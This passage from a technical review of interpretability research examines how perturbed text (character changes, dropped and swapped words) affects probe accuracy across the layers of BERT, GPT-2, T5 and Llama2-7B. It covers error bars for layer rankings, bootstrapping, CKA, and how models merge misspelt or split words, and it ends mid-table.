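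The inequality is most useful for inferring what information an earlier layer contains from the accuracy at a later one. In the worked example, the retrained probe classifies 84% of the perturbed texts correctly at layer 12. Some classifier must be able to match that accuracy from the full set of hidden states at layer 6, because it could run blocks 7 to 12 and apply the layer-12 probe. Yet the retrained probe at layer 6 reaches only 74%. The information needed to close this 10-point gap was still present at layer 6, either at other positions or in a form that a linear probe can't use.

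However, the inequality can't show where information disappears. The argument of Pimentel and colleagues implies that different perturbed texts almost certainly have different hidden states at every layer, so the mutual information stays the same across layers while probe accuracy rises and falls. Probe accuracy measures *usable information* in the sense of *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), and processing can increase it.

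Measuring mutual information directly would have its own problems. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes a network in which the estimated information about the input was higher in the fourth layer than in the third throughout training. Under the inequality, the true values cannot increase from the third layer to the fourth. The third layer had fewer units, so the estimation method could distinguish fewer of its states.

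### Error bars for a drop and for a difference between layers

Another sample of 1,000 texts would give slightly different accuracies. When two scores come from the same questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the differences on individual questions. For a probe at one layer, let $d_i$ be 1 if text $i$ goes from right to wrong under the perturbation, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average $\bar d$ is the accuracy drop, and its standard error is

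$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

for $n$ texts. The 95% confidence interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$.

Suppose that at layer 9 of the example, the perturbation changes the probe's prediction from right to wrong on 190 texts and from wrong to right on 30. Accuracy then drops by 16 points, with a standard error of 1.4 and an interval from 13.3 to 18.7. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different texts would raise the standard error to 1.7.

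McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether there is a drop. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) calls it the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data. Here the test statistic is $(190-30)^2/(190+30) \approx 116$, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

To compare two layers, we subtract each text's value of $d_i$ at layer 6 from its value at layer 9 and put these differences into the same formula. If 180 texts go from right to wrong at layer 6 and 40 go the other way, and the values at the two layers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. The drop at layer 9 is 2 points larger than the drop at layer 6, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so we can't conclude that layer 9 has the larger drop. Under the same assumptions, a study would need about 3,900 pairs for an 80% chance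 of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

The evidence for layer 6 is no stronger. Its share of above-chance accuracy lost is 7 points higher than layer 9's, but the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. The drop grows much more clearly between layers 3 and 6, by 8 points with a margin of error of less than 3. The safest description is therefore a range, with nearly all of the drop present by layer 6 and little change after that.

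#### Bootstrapping over texts

A bootstrap gives intervals for all four measures at once.

1. Draw 1,000 texts from the test set at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For every text drawn, take its clean and perturbed predictions at all layers.
3. Recompute the measures, the differences between layers and the ranking.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity is its interval.

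Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula above is enough. It is more useful for a ratio, such as the share of above-chance accuracy lost, because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain.

The resampling must keep random perturbations of the same text together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with all paraphrases of a question. In a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

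This bootstrap treats the probes as fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. The second kind is absent here because a fitted linear probe always gives the same output for the same input. But a probe fitted on different training texts would give somewhat different outputs. Refitting the probes on a few dozen resamples of the training texts shows how much this affects the layer scores.

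### Why there is always a top three

Neerudu and colleagues mark the three most affected layers for each task and perturbation, which gives the order of the drops but not their size. Any twelve scores have a top three, even if the differences between them are only noise.

Suppose a perturbation changes whether the probe is right on 15% of RTE's validation examples, equally often in each direction, so the true drop in accuracy is zero at every layer. If the sampling errors at the twelve layers were independent, the three largest measured drops would average 3.8, 2.6 and 1.8 points, which would look like a real ranking. The errors are actually correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. This makes the differences between layers smaller, but it also tends to put neighbouring layers at the top together, which looks like an affected region.

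Agreement across perturbations is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the rankings were random, each of the twelve layers would have a 25% chance of appearing in the top three for any one perturbation, and about an 11% chance of doing so for at least four of the eight. On average, one or two layers would therefore look consistently affected by chance. Using the same test texts and probes for every perturbation makes such coincidences even more likely.

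Small validation sets make these problems worse. The sizes below come from Wang and colleagues' dataset, and the margins of error are again for a case where 15% of the predictions change between right and wrong with no true drop in accuracy.

| Task | Validation examples | Effect of one example on accuracy | 95% margin of error for a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.11 points | ±2.6 points |
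| MRPC | 408 | 0.25 points | ±3.8 points |
| RTE | 277 | 0.36 points | ±4.6 points |
| WNLI | 71 | 1.41 points | ±9.0 points |

On RTE, a one-point difference between two layers corresponds to about three examples. On WNLI, each example changes the score by 1.41 points, and every drop is a multiple of that, so ties between layers are likely. Sorting software often breaks ties by list position, which can systematically favour the first or last layers.

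The 71 WNLI examples aren't independent either, because one sentence can yield several examples, one for each noun that might replace its pronoun. The true margin of error is probably larger than 9 points as a result. Card and colleagues estimated that WNLI's test set, about twice as large, could reliably detect only improvements of more than 5 points over the best model of the time.

RTE also needs a majority-class baseline. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that its validation set splits 52.7% to 47.3%, so always choosing the more common label gives 52.7% accuracy. Using 50% as the baseline would overstate the advantage of a probe that scores 60% by more than a third.

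Card and colleagues explain that small samples exaggerate the effects they detect, because only an overestimate is large enough to be significant. Picking the largest of twelve drops similarly exaggerates its size, since the chosen layer is likely to be one whose measured drop was increased by error. One remedy is to choose the layer using one half of the test texts and measure its drop on the other half.

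#### Putting a number on the ranking

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, support reporting a ranking with a measure of its authority. One such measure is the share of bootstrap resamples in which each layer ranks first or in the top three.

They also show that the standard bootstrap is unreliable when two of the ranked quantities are nearly tied. In the worked example, layer 9 would have a larger drop than layer 6 in about 92% of resamples. This figure overstates the evidence for layer 9 because the resamples come from the observed data, in which layer 9 is already ahead, possibly by chance. If the two layers were truly tied, one of them would lead by this much or more in about 15% of studies.

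Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer texts than the test set contains. With resamples of 250 texts instead of 1,000, layer 9 would beat layer 6 only about 76% of the time. No size is obviously best, so it makes sense to report the result for two or three.

### Reading the shape of the curve

Plotting the drop at every layer with its interval is more informative than a ranking, but the shape of the curve can still be due to chance. Yu and colleagues found layer curves with two peaks, curves with one peak in the middle, and curves with scattered late peaks, and they interpreted a dip below chance in one model as active suppression. These curves came from subsets of 50 samples. In a balanced subset of that size, the AUC at a layer with no signal has a standard error of about 0.08, so a dip would have to reach about 0.34 to stand out from 0.5. In their full analysis, removing a single layer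 changed the AUC by less than 0.007, so no layer was indispensable, even where the curve had a clear peak.

An accuracy drop that grows with depth is especially easy to misread, because later probes usually have more accuracy to lose. If a perturbation removes 40% of each probe's accuracy above the 50% chance level, layers with clean accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% show drops of 4, 10 and 16 points.

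| Shape of the drop | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in step with clean accuracy | The harm arose earlier or at other positions and shows up as the label becomes readable | Whether the above-chance share lost is flat, and whether token averages already drop in earlier layers |
| Rises early, then stays level | The early blocks do the harm and the later ones pass it on | Whether clean accuracy also levels off |
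| Jumps between two layers | The blocks in between handle the perturbed text badly, or the read position first receives the damaged information there | Probes at every layer in the gap and at other positions, then activation patching |
| Rises, then falls | Later blocks recover the label from other positions or return it to the usual direction | Whether the readability loss or the mismatch shrinks |
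| Large only at the last layer | The last block depends on a direction that the perturbation disturbs, or the last saved state has gone through an extra step | The retrained probe and, for GPT-2 and T5, the state before the final normalisation |
| Goes up and down from layer to layer | Noise | More texts and more random perturbations of each text |
| Close to zero everywhere | The model is robust, or the probes were close to guessing on clean text | Clean accuracy minus the best constant guess |

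## What has been found in finetuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5

Only Neerudu and colleagues appear to have ranked the layers of finetuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5 by how much perturbed text lowers the accuracy of linear probes. Their rankings are weaker evidence than the paper's conclusions suggest. The paper also reports all the scores for the models' final answers, which help to explain why.

The study covers nine GLUE tasks. Five were introduced earlier, and the other four are QQP (whether two Quora questions mean the same thing), STS-B (how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5), MNLI (whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). The team downloaded BERT models that others had finetuned, but finetuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves. Differences between BERT and the other two may therefore come partly from how each was trained.

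For the layer analysis, they fitted a logistic regression to each layer's hidden states on a task's training data. They then used each regression to predict the labels of the clean and perturbed validation data, and marked the three layers where the perturbation affected performance most.

### Which layers came out on top

| Model | Hidden state probed | Layers reported as most affected |
|---|---|---|
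| BERT | Classification token | The later layers (main text), or the initial and last layers (figure caption) |
| GPT-2 | Last token | The initial layers, among others |
| T5 | Decoder | Similar to GPT-2, with some middle layers |

The two descriptions of BERT don't quite agree. Both could be true if early layers were often in the top three but late layers were there more often. Readers can't check this from the figures, which show ranks as colours and don't give the sizes of the drops.

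The caption's most specific claim is that adding words mainly affects BERT's lower layers, and it suggests that these layers are interpreting the extra context. But adding words hardly changed BERT's answers. Outside CoLA, its eight robustness scores for this perturbation ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, and six were 0.99 or higher. A small effect on the final answer doesn't rule out a large one in an early layer, since later layers can recover the label from other positions. Still, the drops used to rank the layers may well have all been close to zero, in which case the top three are mostly due to chance.

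Neerudu and colleagues also conclude that the most affected layers tend to be the same across models. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that perturbations most affect the later layers in BERT and the initial layers in GPT-2. The claim is even harder to assess for T5, because they probed its decoder, whose layers aren't counterparts of BERT's. T5's probe accuracy rose in the first few decoder layers and then stayed roughly constant, from which they infer that the encoder had already done most of the processing. That seems right, but it means we can learn little about the encoder from the rankings. The paper also doesn't specify which decoder position the probes read or what input the decoder received, both of which can change the result.

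Swapped words tended to affect several layers in each model. The paper interprets this as a sign that information about context is spread across the network. But one early fault may also carry through to every later layer. The size of the drop at each layer could help distinguish these explanations, which a ranking of the layers can't do.

The probes were also trained on the same training sets as the finetuned models, and this can distort the results, especially for the late layers.

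No published work seems to have replicated these rankings. The closest later work, *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studies larger decoders and measures distances between hidden states instead of training probes for a task's labels. A reanalysis should be fairly easy, since Neerudu and colleagues released their code and models. Reporting the drop sizes and their margins of error would answer many of the questions above.

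### What the models' answers reveal

A robustness score is a ratio, so interpreting it requires the clean accuracy. The most striking score outside CoLA is BERT's 0.43 on MRPC, the paraphrase task, when characters are changed. BERT's clean accuracy was 83.1%, so its accuracy on the perturbed pairs was about 36%.

That is far worse than coin-flipping, which is odd for a model that has merely become confused. The likely reason is a shift towards one answer. About 68% of MRPC pairs are equivalent, so a model that always answered "not equivalent" would get about 32% right. Suppose BERT's answers had lost all connection with the correct labels, and that it called a share $q$ of the pairs equivalent. Its expected accuracy would be

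$$0.68q + 0.32(1-q) = 0.32 + 0.36q$$

An accuracy of 0.357 gives $q \approx 0.10$, and $q$ would be even smaller if the answers still carried some information about the labels. So unless BERT did worse than random guessing, it called at most about one pair in ten equivalent. This makes sense because shared words are a strong clue in this task, and random typos in both sentences destroy most of the word matches.

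T5 shows the same tendency, but less strongly. Its score of 0.65 corresponds to 56% accuracy, which is also lower than it would get by always answering "equivalent".

If the classification token's hidden states all shift towards the "not equivalent" side, a probe on a late layer may lose more than 40 points, even though a new threshold would recover many of them. MRPC should therefore be scored by balanced accuracy, or with a probe whose constant has been refitted on perturbed text.

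BERT's eight WNLI scores are all 1.00, which strengthens the earlier suspicion that it always gave the same answer. With fewer than 150 test examples, a single extra mistake would have lowered a score to 0.99. GPT-2 and T5 started at 63.7% and 61.6% accuracy, slightly below the 65% from always giving the common label, and several perturbations raised their accuracy. T5 scored 1.05 without nouns, or about 64.7% accuracy, probably because the perturbation pushed more of its answers towards the common label. Ranking the layers of such a model by their accuracy drop on WNLI has little meaning.

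Changing characters in the text lowered BERT's accuracy on RTE to about 53%. Judging by the balance of labels in the validation set, that is roughly what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

#### Which perturbations did the most harm

Neerudu and colleagues report that changing characters was the most harmful perturbation, followed by dropping nouns and verbs. The table shows BERT's scores averaged over tasks, with and without CoLA. In CoLA, dropping a word often changes the correct label.

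| Perturbation | Average over nine tasks | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Change characters | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Drop nouns | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Drop verbs | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Swap words | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Drop last word | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Drop first word | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Add words | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Switch gender | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The results for characters and nouns still hold when CoLA is excluded, but the result for verbs does not, since dropping every verb then did about as much harm as dropping only the last word. BERT's heavy reliance on verbs is therefore largely specific to judging grammar.

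Character changes can also have a larger effect in such comparisons because a 10% chance of changing each character can damage far more than 10% of the words. The same issue arises in *How Perturbations Propagate*, which tested pretrained GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages. Replacing 5% of characters raised the model's average loss per token from 3.9 to 6.1, while replacing 5% of tokens with random ones raised it only to 4.8. These conditions aren't equally severe, since a 5% chance per character changes about 23% of five-letter words. Retokenisation also makes the losses harder to compare because the model has different tokens to predict.

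### Is GPT-2 more robust than BERT?

Neerudu and colleagues rank GPT-2 as the most robust model, followed by T5 and then BERT, and suggest that GPT-2 may suit tasks with noisy input. Averaging the 72 published classification scores for each model gives the same order, with 0.90 for GPT-2, 0.88 for T5 and 0.87 for BERT. But GPT-2 scored lowest of the three on unperturbed text in eight of the nine tasks.

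| Task | BERT, clean | GPT-2, clean | BERT, average robustness | GPT-2, average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.564 | 0.417 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SST-2 | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MRPC | 0.831 | 0.721 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| STS-B | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| QQP | 0.888 | 0.877 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MNLI | 0.841 | 0.818 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| QNLI | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| RTE | 0.641 | 0.567 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
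| WNLI | 0.651 | 0.637 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

GPT-2's lead over BERT comes almost entirely from CoLA, MRPC and RTE. On the other six tasks, the two models' averages differ by about 0.001. GPT-2 was much weaker than BERT on all three tasks where it leads, and on two of them it was barely better than always giving the same answer.

GPT-2's accuracy on MRPC was 72.1%, only 4 points higher than if it had answered "equivalent" every time. If a perturbation made both models give that constant answer, GPT-2's robustness score would still be 0.94 and BERT's would be 0.82. A model that shifts towards answering "not equivalent", as BERT seems to have done, can score below 0.40. With changed characters, GPT-2 scored 0.97 and BERT 0.43, but this difference may reflect which answer each model shifted towards more than how much of its ability to do the task remained. GPT-2's accuracy on those pairs was about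 70%, little better than always answering "equivalent".

STS-B is a useful check because it is scored by correlation, so a model that guesses scores about zero. On this task, GPT-2 scored well below BERT on clean text and was also slightly less robust.

For someone choosing a model, accuracy on the perturbed text matters more than the ratio. Both models clearly work in 32 combinations of task and perturbation across SST-2, QQP, MNLI and QNLI. GPT-2 was clearly more accurate than BERT in three of them: QQP without nouns, QQP with changed characters and QNLI without nouns. The best evidence of a real advantage is QQP with changed characters, where GPT-2 got about 83% right and BERT about 78%, although BERT was slightly ahead on clean text. QQP is so large that chance can't explain the gap. But when characters were changed in the other tasks, the models were level on SST-2 and BERT was ahead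 on MNLI and QNLI.

The generation tasks, which were run only on GPT-2 and T5, show a similar pattern. When characters were changed in news articles, T5's ROUGE-1 score for summarising them fell to 59% of its value on clean text, and GPT-2's fell to 82%. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. T5's perturbed score was still higher, at about 0.20 against 0.17, because its clean score was 0.341 and GPT-2's was 0.212.

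These results don't show that GPT-2 is less robust than BERT, and the reported difference is too weak a basis for explaining why their layer rankings differ. When a model gives nearly the same answer for every input, as GPT-2 does on MRPC and RTE, its probes probably have little accuracy to lose at any layer.

### How finetuning changes each layer

Any ranking of layers in a finetuned model also depends on what finetuning did to them. Neerudu and colleagues measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of hidden states without training a probe. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens in each text, for T5 in the encoder, and did so before and after finetuning. For each version of a layer, one then builds a table of how similar every text is to every other. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, computed from dot products and centred around zero, then

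$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2 \,\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A CKA of 1 means the texts have the same arrangement relative to one another. Rotating all the hidden states together leaves CKA unchanged, but a probe trained before the rotation would no longer work. So CKA can't detect some of the changes that affect a probe trained on clean text.

In most comparisons, similarity to the pretrained model fell gradually in the early layers and faster in the later ones. GPT-2's last layers changed more than BERT's, but fewer of its layers changed. T5 showed a pattern similar to BERT's, with larger changes. For BERT and GPT-2, finetuning on RTE and WNLI changed the hidden states least. These are the smallest of the five training sets listed earlier, so finetuning on them probably involved fewer updates.

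Two details may be artefacts. The first is that T5's similarity rose again from layer 11 to layer 12 on some tasks. Neerudu and colleagues suggest that this is related to the decoder that follows, but the library's last entry for T5 has also gone through the final normalisation, which rescales each token's vector by a different amount and so can change CKA. The second is GPT-2's generally higher CKA, which they interpret as a sign that its pretrained representations apply more widely. However, CKA is sensitive to a few dimensions with very high variance, which is why *How Perturbations Propagate* removes the top five. If such dimensions dominate GPT-2's hidden states and finetuning doesn't change them, CKA will stay high however much the other dimensions change.

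Merchant and colleagues found further support for the main pattern in BERT by comparing 5,000 token representations before and after finetuning, using a related measure of similarity. They pretrained BERT three times and averaged the results so that their findings wouldn't depend on one pretrained model. The differences appeared in the top layers after finetuning on MNLI or on answering questions about Wikipedia passages, but began around layer 5 after finetuning on grammatical parsing.

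Finetuning removed little of the linguistic information in BERT. Merchant and colleagues trained small neural networks with access to all of BERT's layers on eight linguistic tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. Finetuning BERT on MNLI lowered the networks' scores by 0.2 to 2.2 points, while giving BERT random weights lowered them by 6 to 40 points, both relative to pretrained BERT. Zhou and Srikumar likewise found that finetuning moves the representations of examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves their original arrangement.

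BERT's later layers may look the most affected because finetuning leaves the probes there with more accuracy to lose. Neerudu and colleagues trained probes on both the pretrained and the finetuned models, and found that probe accuracy differed more between the two where CKA was lower. But they report perturbation rankings only for the finetuned models, so the effect of finetuning on the accuracy drops in later layers remains unknown.

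Merchant and colleagues also found that finetuning changes the hidden states less for sentences from outside the finetuning domain. If the same holds for misspelt text, the later layers may process it more as the pretrained model would. A probe trained on clean text would then fail on misspelt text because the finetuned features hadn't fully formed. One could test this by computing CKA between the pretrained and finetuned models' hidden states, once on clean text and once on misspelt copies of it. A higher value for the misspelt copies would support this explanation.

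The distance between original and perturbed states is smaller in the last layer. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* attributes this to finetuning, which makes the last layer act more like a classifier than a general encoder. This is compatible with the BERT caption, which lists the last layer among the most affected, since even a small change in the hidden state can flip the label.

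A layer with high probe accuracy isn't necessarily important for the task. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues replaced some of BERT's pretrained layers with random weights and then finetuned the whole model. The layers with high probing scores on GLUE tasks were neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy. Their experiment concerns what pretraining contributes, since finetuning can repair a randomised layer, but it is a reason to be careful about using probe accuracy to infer which layers the model relies on.

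### Word order, layer by layer

Changes in word order have been studied in much more detail, though in pretrained models. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell whether a noun is the subject or the object of its clause. Each probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units, trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. They trained one probe for every layer of BERT and GPT-2, and another for the word embeddings before any position information is added.

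In most sentences, the words alone are enough to tell the subject from the object. Given "chef", "chopped" and "onion", hardly anyone needs word order to tell who did the chopping. The probes were accurate on these typical nouns from layer 0 onwards. For atypical nouns, such as the onion in "The onion chopped the chef", accuracy was low in the early layers and became high only after the middle of the network. Because typical nouns are far more common, an average over all nouns would have suggested that grammatical roles were already encoded at layer 0.

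The atypical curve starts low partly because of how the nouns were selected. A noun counted as atypical if the probe on the word embeddings got its role wrong, so that probe scores zero on this group by definition. The rise through the later layers is still informative.

Papadimitriou and colleagues isolated the effect of word order by swapping the subject and object of real sentences and keeping all the other words in place. Probes in the higher layers classified both versions correctly, so the model's hidden states for the same noun must depend on its position. Unlike most perturbations, this swap changes the correct label in a known way. A robust model should change its answer, so the test doesn't reward a model for ignoring its input.

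They also shuffled words locally, moving each word by at most two places. Accuracy on atypical nouns was close to chance, while accuracy on typical nouns stayed steady through the layers. The paper describes the probes in this test as also trained on shuffled sentences, although its introduction mentions only standard training data. If the probes were retrained on shuffled sentences, the near-chance accuracy means that the roles of atypical nouns were no longer readable. Otherwise, some of the errors could come from the mismatch between training and test sentences.

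The same split would improve a study of GLUE tasks. Many film reviews contain a word like "thrilling" that is enough to determine the label, so swapping words should do little harm at any layer. Others depend on order, as in "not good, just long" and "not long, just good". Neerudu and colleagues found that swapping words left BERT with 98% of its accuracy on SST-2, but this average could hide a large drop in a small group of order-dependent reviews. The layers where that drop appears would be more interesting than the layers that rank highest overall.

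A general measure of similarity can also give a very different result from a probe when text is shuffled. In pretrained GPT-2, *How Perturbations Propagate* found that CKA between clean and shuffled text stayed comparatively high, while character changes and typos lowered it most. Yet in the probing experiment, local shuffling removed the information about atypical nouns from both GPT-2 and BERT. The two experiments used different texts and shuffling rules, but the contrast is plausible because the role of a few nouns accounts for only a small part of the hidden states. The low CKA for typos is harder to interpret because a typo can change the number of tokens, and CKA then compares positions that no longer hold the same words.

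### Unfamiliar domains and noisy training data

Text can also be unusual without being damaged, as when a model trained on news articles reads film reviews. In *Analyzing the Domain Robustness of Pretrained Language Models, Layer by Layer*, Ramesh Kashyap, Mehnaz and colleagues (2021) measured the distance between the hidden states for two domains. In pretrained models, this distance grew from the lower to the upper layers. It was larger in models with extra pretraining on text from one domain, and in distilled models, which are smaller copies trained to imitate a larger one. But their probes found similar amounts of syntactic and semantic information in similar layers for text from an unseen domain.

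So the upper layers can change a lot while the linguistic information in them remains readable. For typos, this is another reason not to assume that the layer with the largest distance is the most harmed. The comparison between domain changes and typos is limited, because a change of domain leaves the words intact, while a typo can destroy the one word that a label depends on.

Noise in the training data is a separate matter, although papers often use the same terms for it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) finetuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on data with wrong labels, typos or grammatical errors (such as "is" in place of "are") at rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. It then tested all of them on the same clean text. The accuracies below are for classifying reviews as positive or negative.

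| Model | Clean training data | 40% wrong labels | 40% typos | 40% grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 57.7% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

Wrong labels did serious harm while typos did almost none, but the comparison is probably uneven because the typos changed only about one word in ten in a text. If the 40% is the share of texts affected, about 4% of all words were misspelt, compared with 40% of labels that were wrong.

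Across three models, three tasks and three noise rates, training on typos beat training on clean text in 12 of 27 cases, which doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that typos mostly improved performance. Some results suggest a lot of variation between runs. Llama-2 did better with 30% wrong labels than with none (95.1%), and its question-answering score was much lower at 30% wrong answers than at 40%. The main table has one result per setting, and the repeated runs with different random seeds covered only a small part of the experiment.

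For the layer analysis, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared each model trained on noisy data with its counterpart trained on clean data. CKA was generally high in the early layers and lower in the later ones, where the probes found more information about the task. The differences were usually larger for test examples where the two models gave different answers, but they also appeared where the answers agreed.

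It is tempting to add this to the evidence that noise mainly affects late layers, but the two kinds of experiment vary different things:

| | Noise in training | Noise at test time |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The input text |
| What stays the same | The test text | The weights |
| What a difference at a layer means | Finetuning produced different computations or different inputs to that layer | The same computation received different inputs |

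Finetuning changes late layers the most, so we would expect noisy training data to cause the largest differences there even without another explanation. Noise in the test data doesn't change the weights, and the difference it causes starts in layer 0, at the misspelt word.

A model finetuned on misspelt reviews may cope better with misspelt reviews later. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* suggests that typos in the finetuning data may have made its models more robust, but it tested them only on clean text, which can't show this. A better test would be to finetune one GPT-2 on clean reviews and another on misspelt ones, then run the layer probes on both models with clean and misspelt test reviews. If the drop in probe accuracy from clean to misspelt reviews were smaller in the second model from the earliest layers on, that model would have learned to repair the words themselves.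 If the drop were smaller only in the last layers, the model would more likely have learned to classify damaged representations.

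## How larger decoder models process misspelt words

Early layers can repair a misspelt word only if the model can work out which word its fragments stand for. Models need this ability for ordinary text too, because tokenizers split many correctly spelt words. For instance, a tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Merging such fragments into a representation of one word is called *detokenisation*.

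Character changes may act at different depths from other perturbations. "Delivxrs" enters the model as fragments, and the early blocks may still recover the word from them. If a rule deletes "delivers" instead, the model has no fragments to merge and can at best guess the word from its context. If a rule moves the word, it stays intact, and the harm should begin only where the model starts to use word order. Papadimitriou and colleagues' results on atypical nouns suggest that this is often in the middle layers.

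The evidence for the part of this argument about typos comes from decoders, most of them far larger than BERT-base or GPT-2 small. None of the studies below compares typos with dropped or reordered words in the same model, so the contrast between them remains a hypothesis.

### Recovering a word from its last piece

In a decoder, only the last piece of a word can draw on all the others. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, therefore looked for the whole word in the last piece's hidden state. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 blocks. They split words that its tokenizer keeps whole into two to five pieces, such as "ca / ts" for "cats". In a separate test, they misspelt the words by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. For example, the tokenizer splits "development" without its "p" into "de / vel / oment".

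To read the word from the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, they compared that state with the input embedding $e_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary and took the best match:

$$\hat{t}_\ell = \arg\max_t \; e_t \cdot h_\ell$$

This is a version of the logit lens, which normally uses the output embeddings to read off the model's next-token prediction. It has no weights to train, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the task itself.

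| Input | Correct word at the best layer | Correct word in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly spelt but split | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelt | About 40% | 66% |

Both curves peak near layer 15 and then fall, possibly because the hidden state begins to represent the next token instead of the current word.

The model often recovers a misspelt word, but much less reliably than a split one. Some of this gap may arise because a typo and a random split can divide the same word into different numbers of pieces. The split-word control described earlier would remove that difference in number. The readout can also miss a word that the hidden state encodes in some other form, so the model may still recover some of the remaining 34% of misspelt words.

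### How the pieces come together

Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps. First, in the second and third blocks, the last piece of a word attends more to the piece before it than a single-token word attends to the previous word. In most later blocks, it attends less. Feed-forward layers then add a vector that matches the whole word, a few layers before the word can be read from the hidden state.

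To test the second step, they split words such as "eating" into "eat / ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. These outputs occurred in only about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. The method partly guarantees this result, because they used the same readout to choose which outputs to remove and to score recovery. A test on capital cities avoids this problem. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. That fell to 74% when they removed random feed-forward outputs and to 41% when they removed those that matched the country's name.

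*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) scored different ways of splitting a word into pieces. The score was the similarity, near the end of Llama2-7B, between the last piece's hidden state and the hidden state for the same word as a single token. Scores varied widely, with 0.91 for "po / or" and only 0.48 for "err / or". Low-scoring splits also affected the model's predictions. After "advance / d", its likely continuations included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

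They then built thousands of pairs, each with one successful and one failed split, and patched activations from the successful run into the failed one.

- "Po / or" and "err / or" share their last piece, so the difference between them has to reach that position through attention. Patching the attention output of the second block closed 53% of the gap.
- "Fo / lder" and "fo / od" share their first piece, so attention brings in nearly the same information. The same patch closed only 1% of the gap, but patching the second block's feed-forward output closed 53%.

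Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece. The attention step is fairly specific to split words. Patching it closed 51% of the gap for split words, while a comparable patch closed 6% on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward layer retrieves the word from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the layer's output up from zero and found that the quality of the merged word improved smoothly, which they take as evidence against retrieval of a discrete entry. But if their curve is an average over many words, it could look smooth even if each word had its own sharp threshold.

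#### An early sign of failure

A linear readout can predict early on whether the merge will succeed. Busigin and Pinter computed a direction from the hidden states after the third block by subtracting the mean for the worst fifth of splits from the mean for the best fifth. Projecting new words onto this direction separated good splits from bad with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words. A direction fitted to words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. These figures exclude the middle 60% of splits, which are the hardest to classify, so a detector for all words would do worse.

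In a layer study, linear probes can therefore detect a fault at the damaged word many layers before they can detect the sentence's label at any position. But all the words in this experiment were correctly spelt, and nobody seems to have checked whether the same direction predicts recovery from typos.

### Why the depth is hard to pin down

Llama2-7B seems to merge a word's pieces around layer 3 or around layer 15, depending on the method. For two-piece words, patching the last piece's hidden state at the end of the third block closes at least 80% of the gap, so that state already contains most of what determines the outcome. It doesn't most closely resemble the word's input embedding until near layer 15. Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer for words that the tokenizer always splits. They inserted the last piece's hidden state into a prompt for repeating the word, and this worked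 best with states from layers 5 to 7.

These results are compatible because the information that identifies a word can be present well before a particular readout can decode it. A claim that typos act "at layer 15" would therefore depend on the readout as much as on the model.

The depth also differs between models. Busigin and Pinter repeated the patching in twelve decoders and recorded how many blocks each needed to close 80% of the gap.

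| How the model represents position | Models | Blocks for two pieces | Blocks for four pieces |
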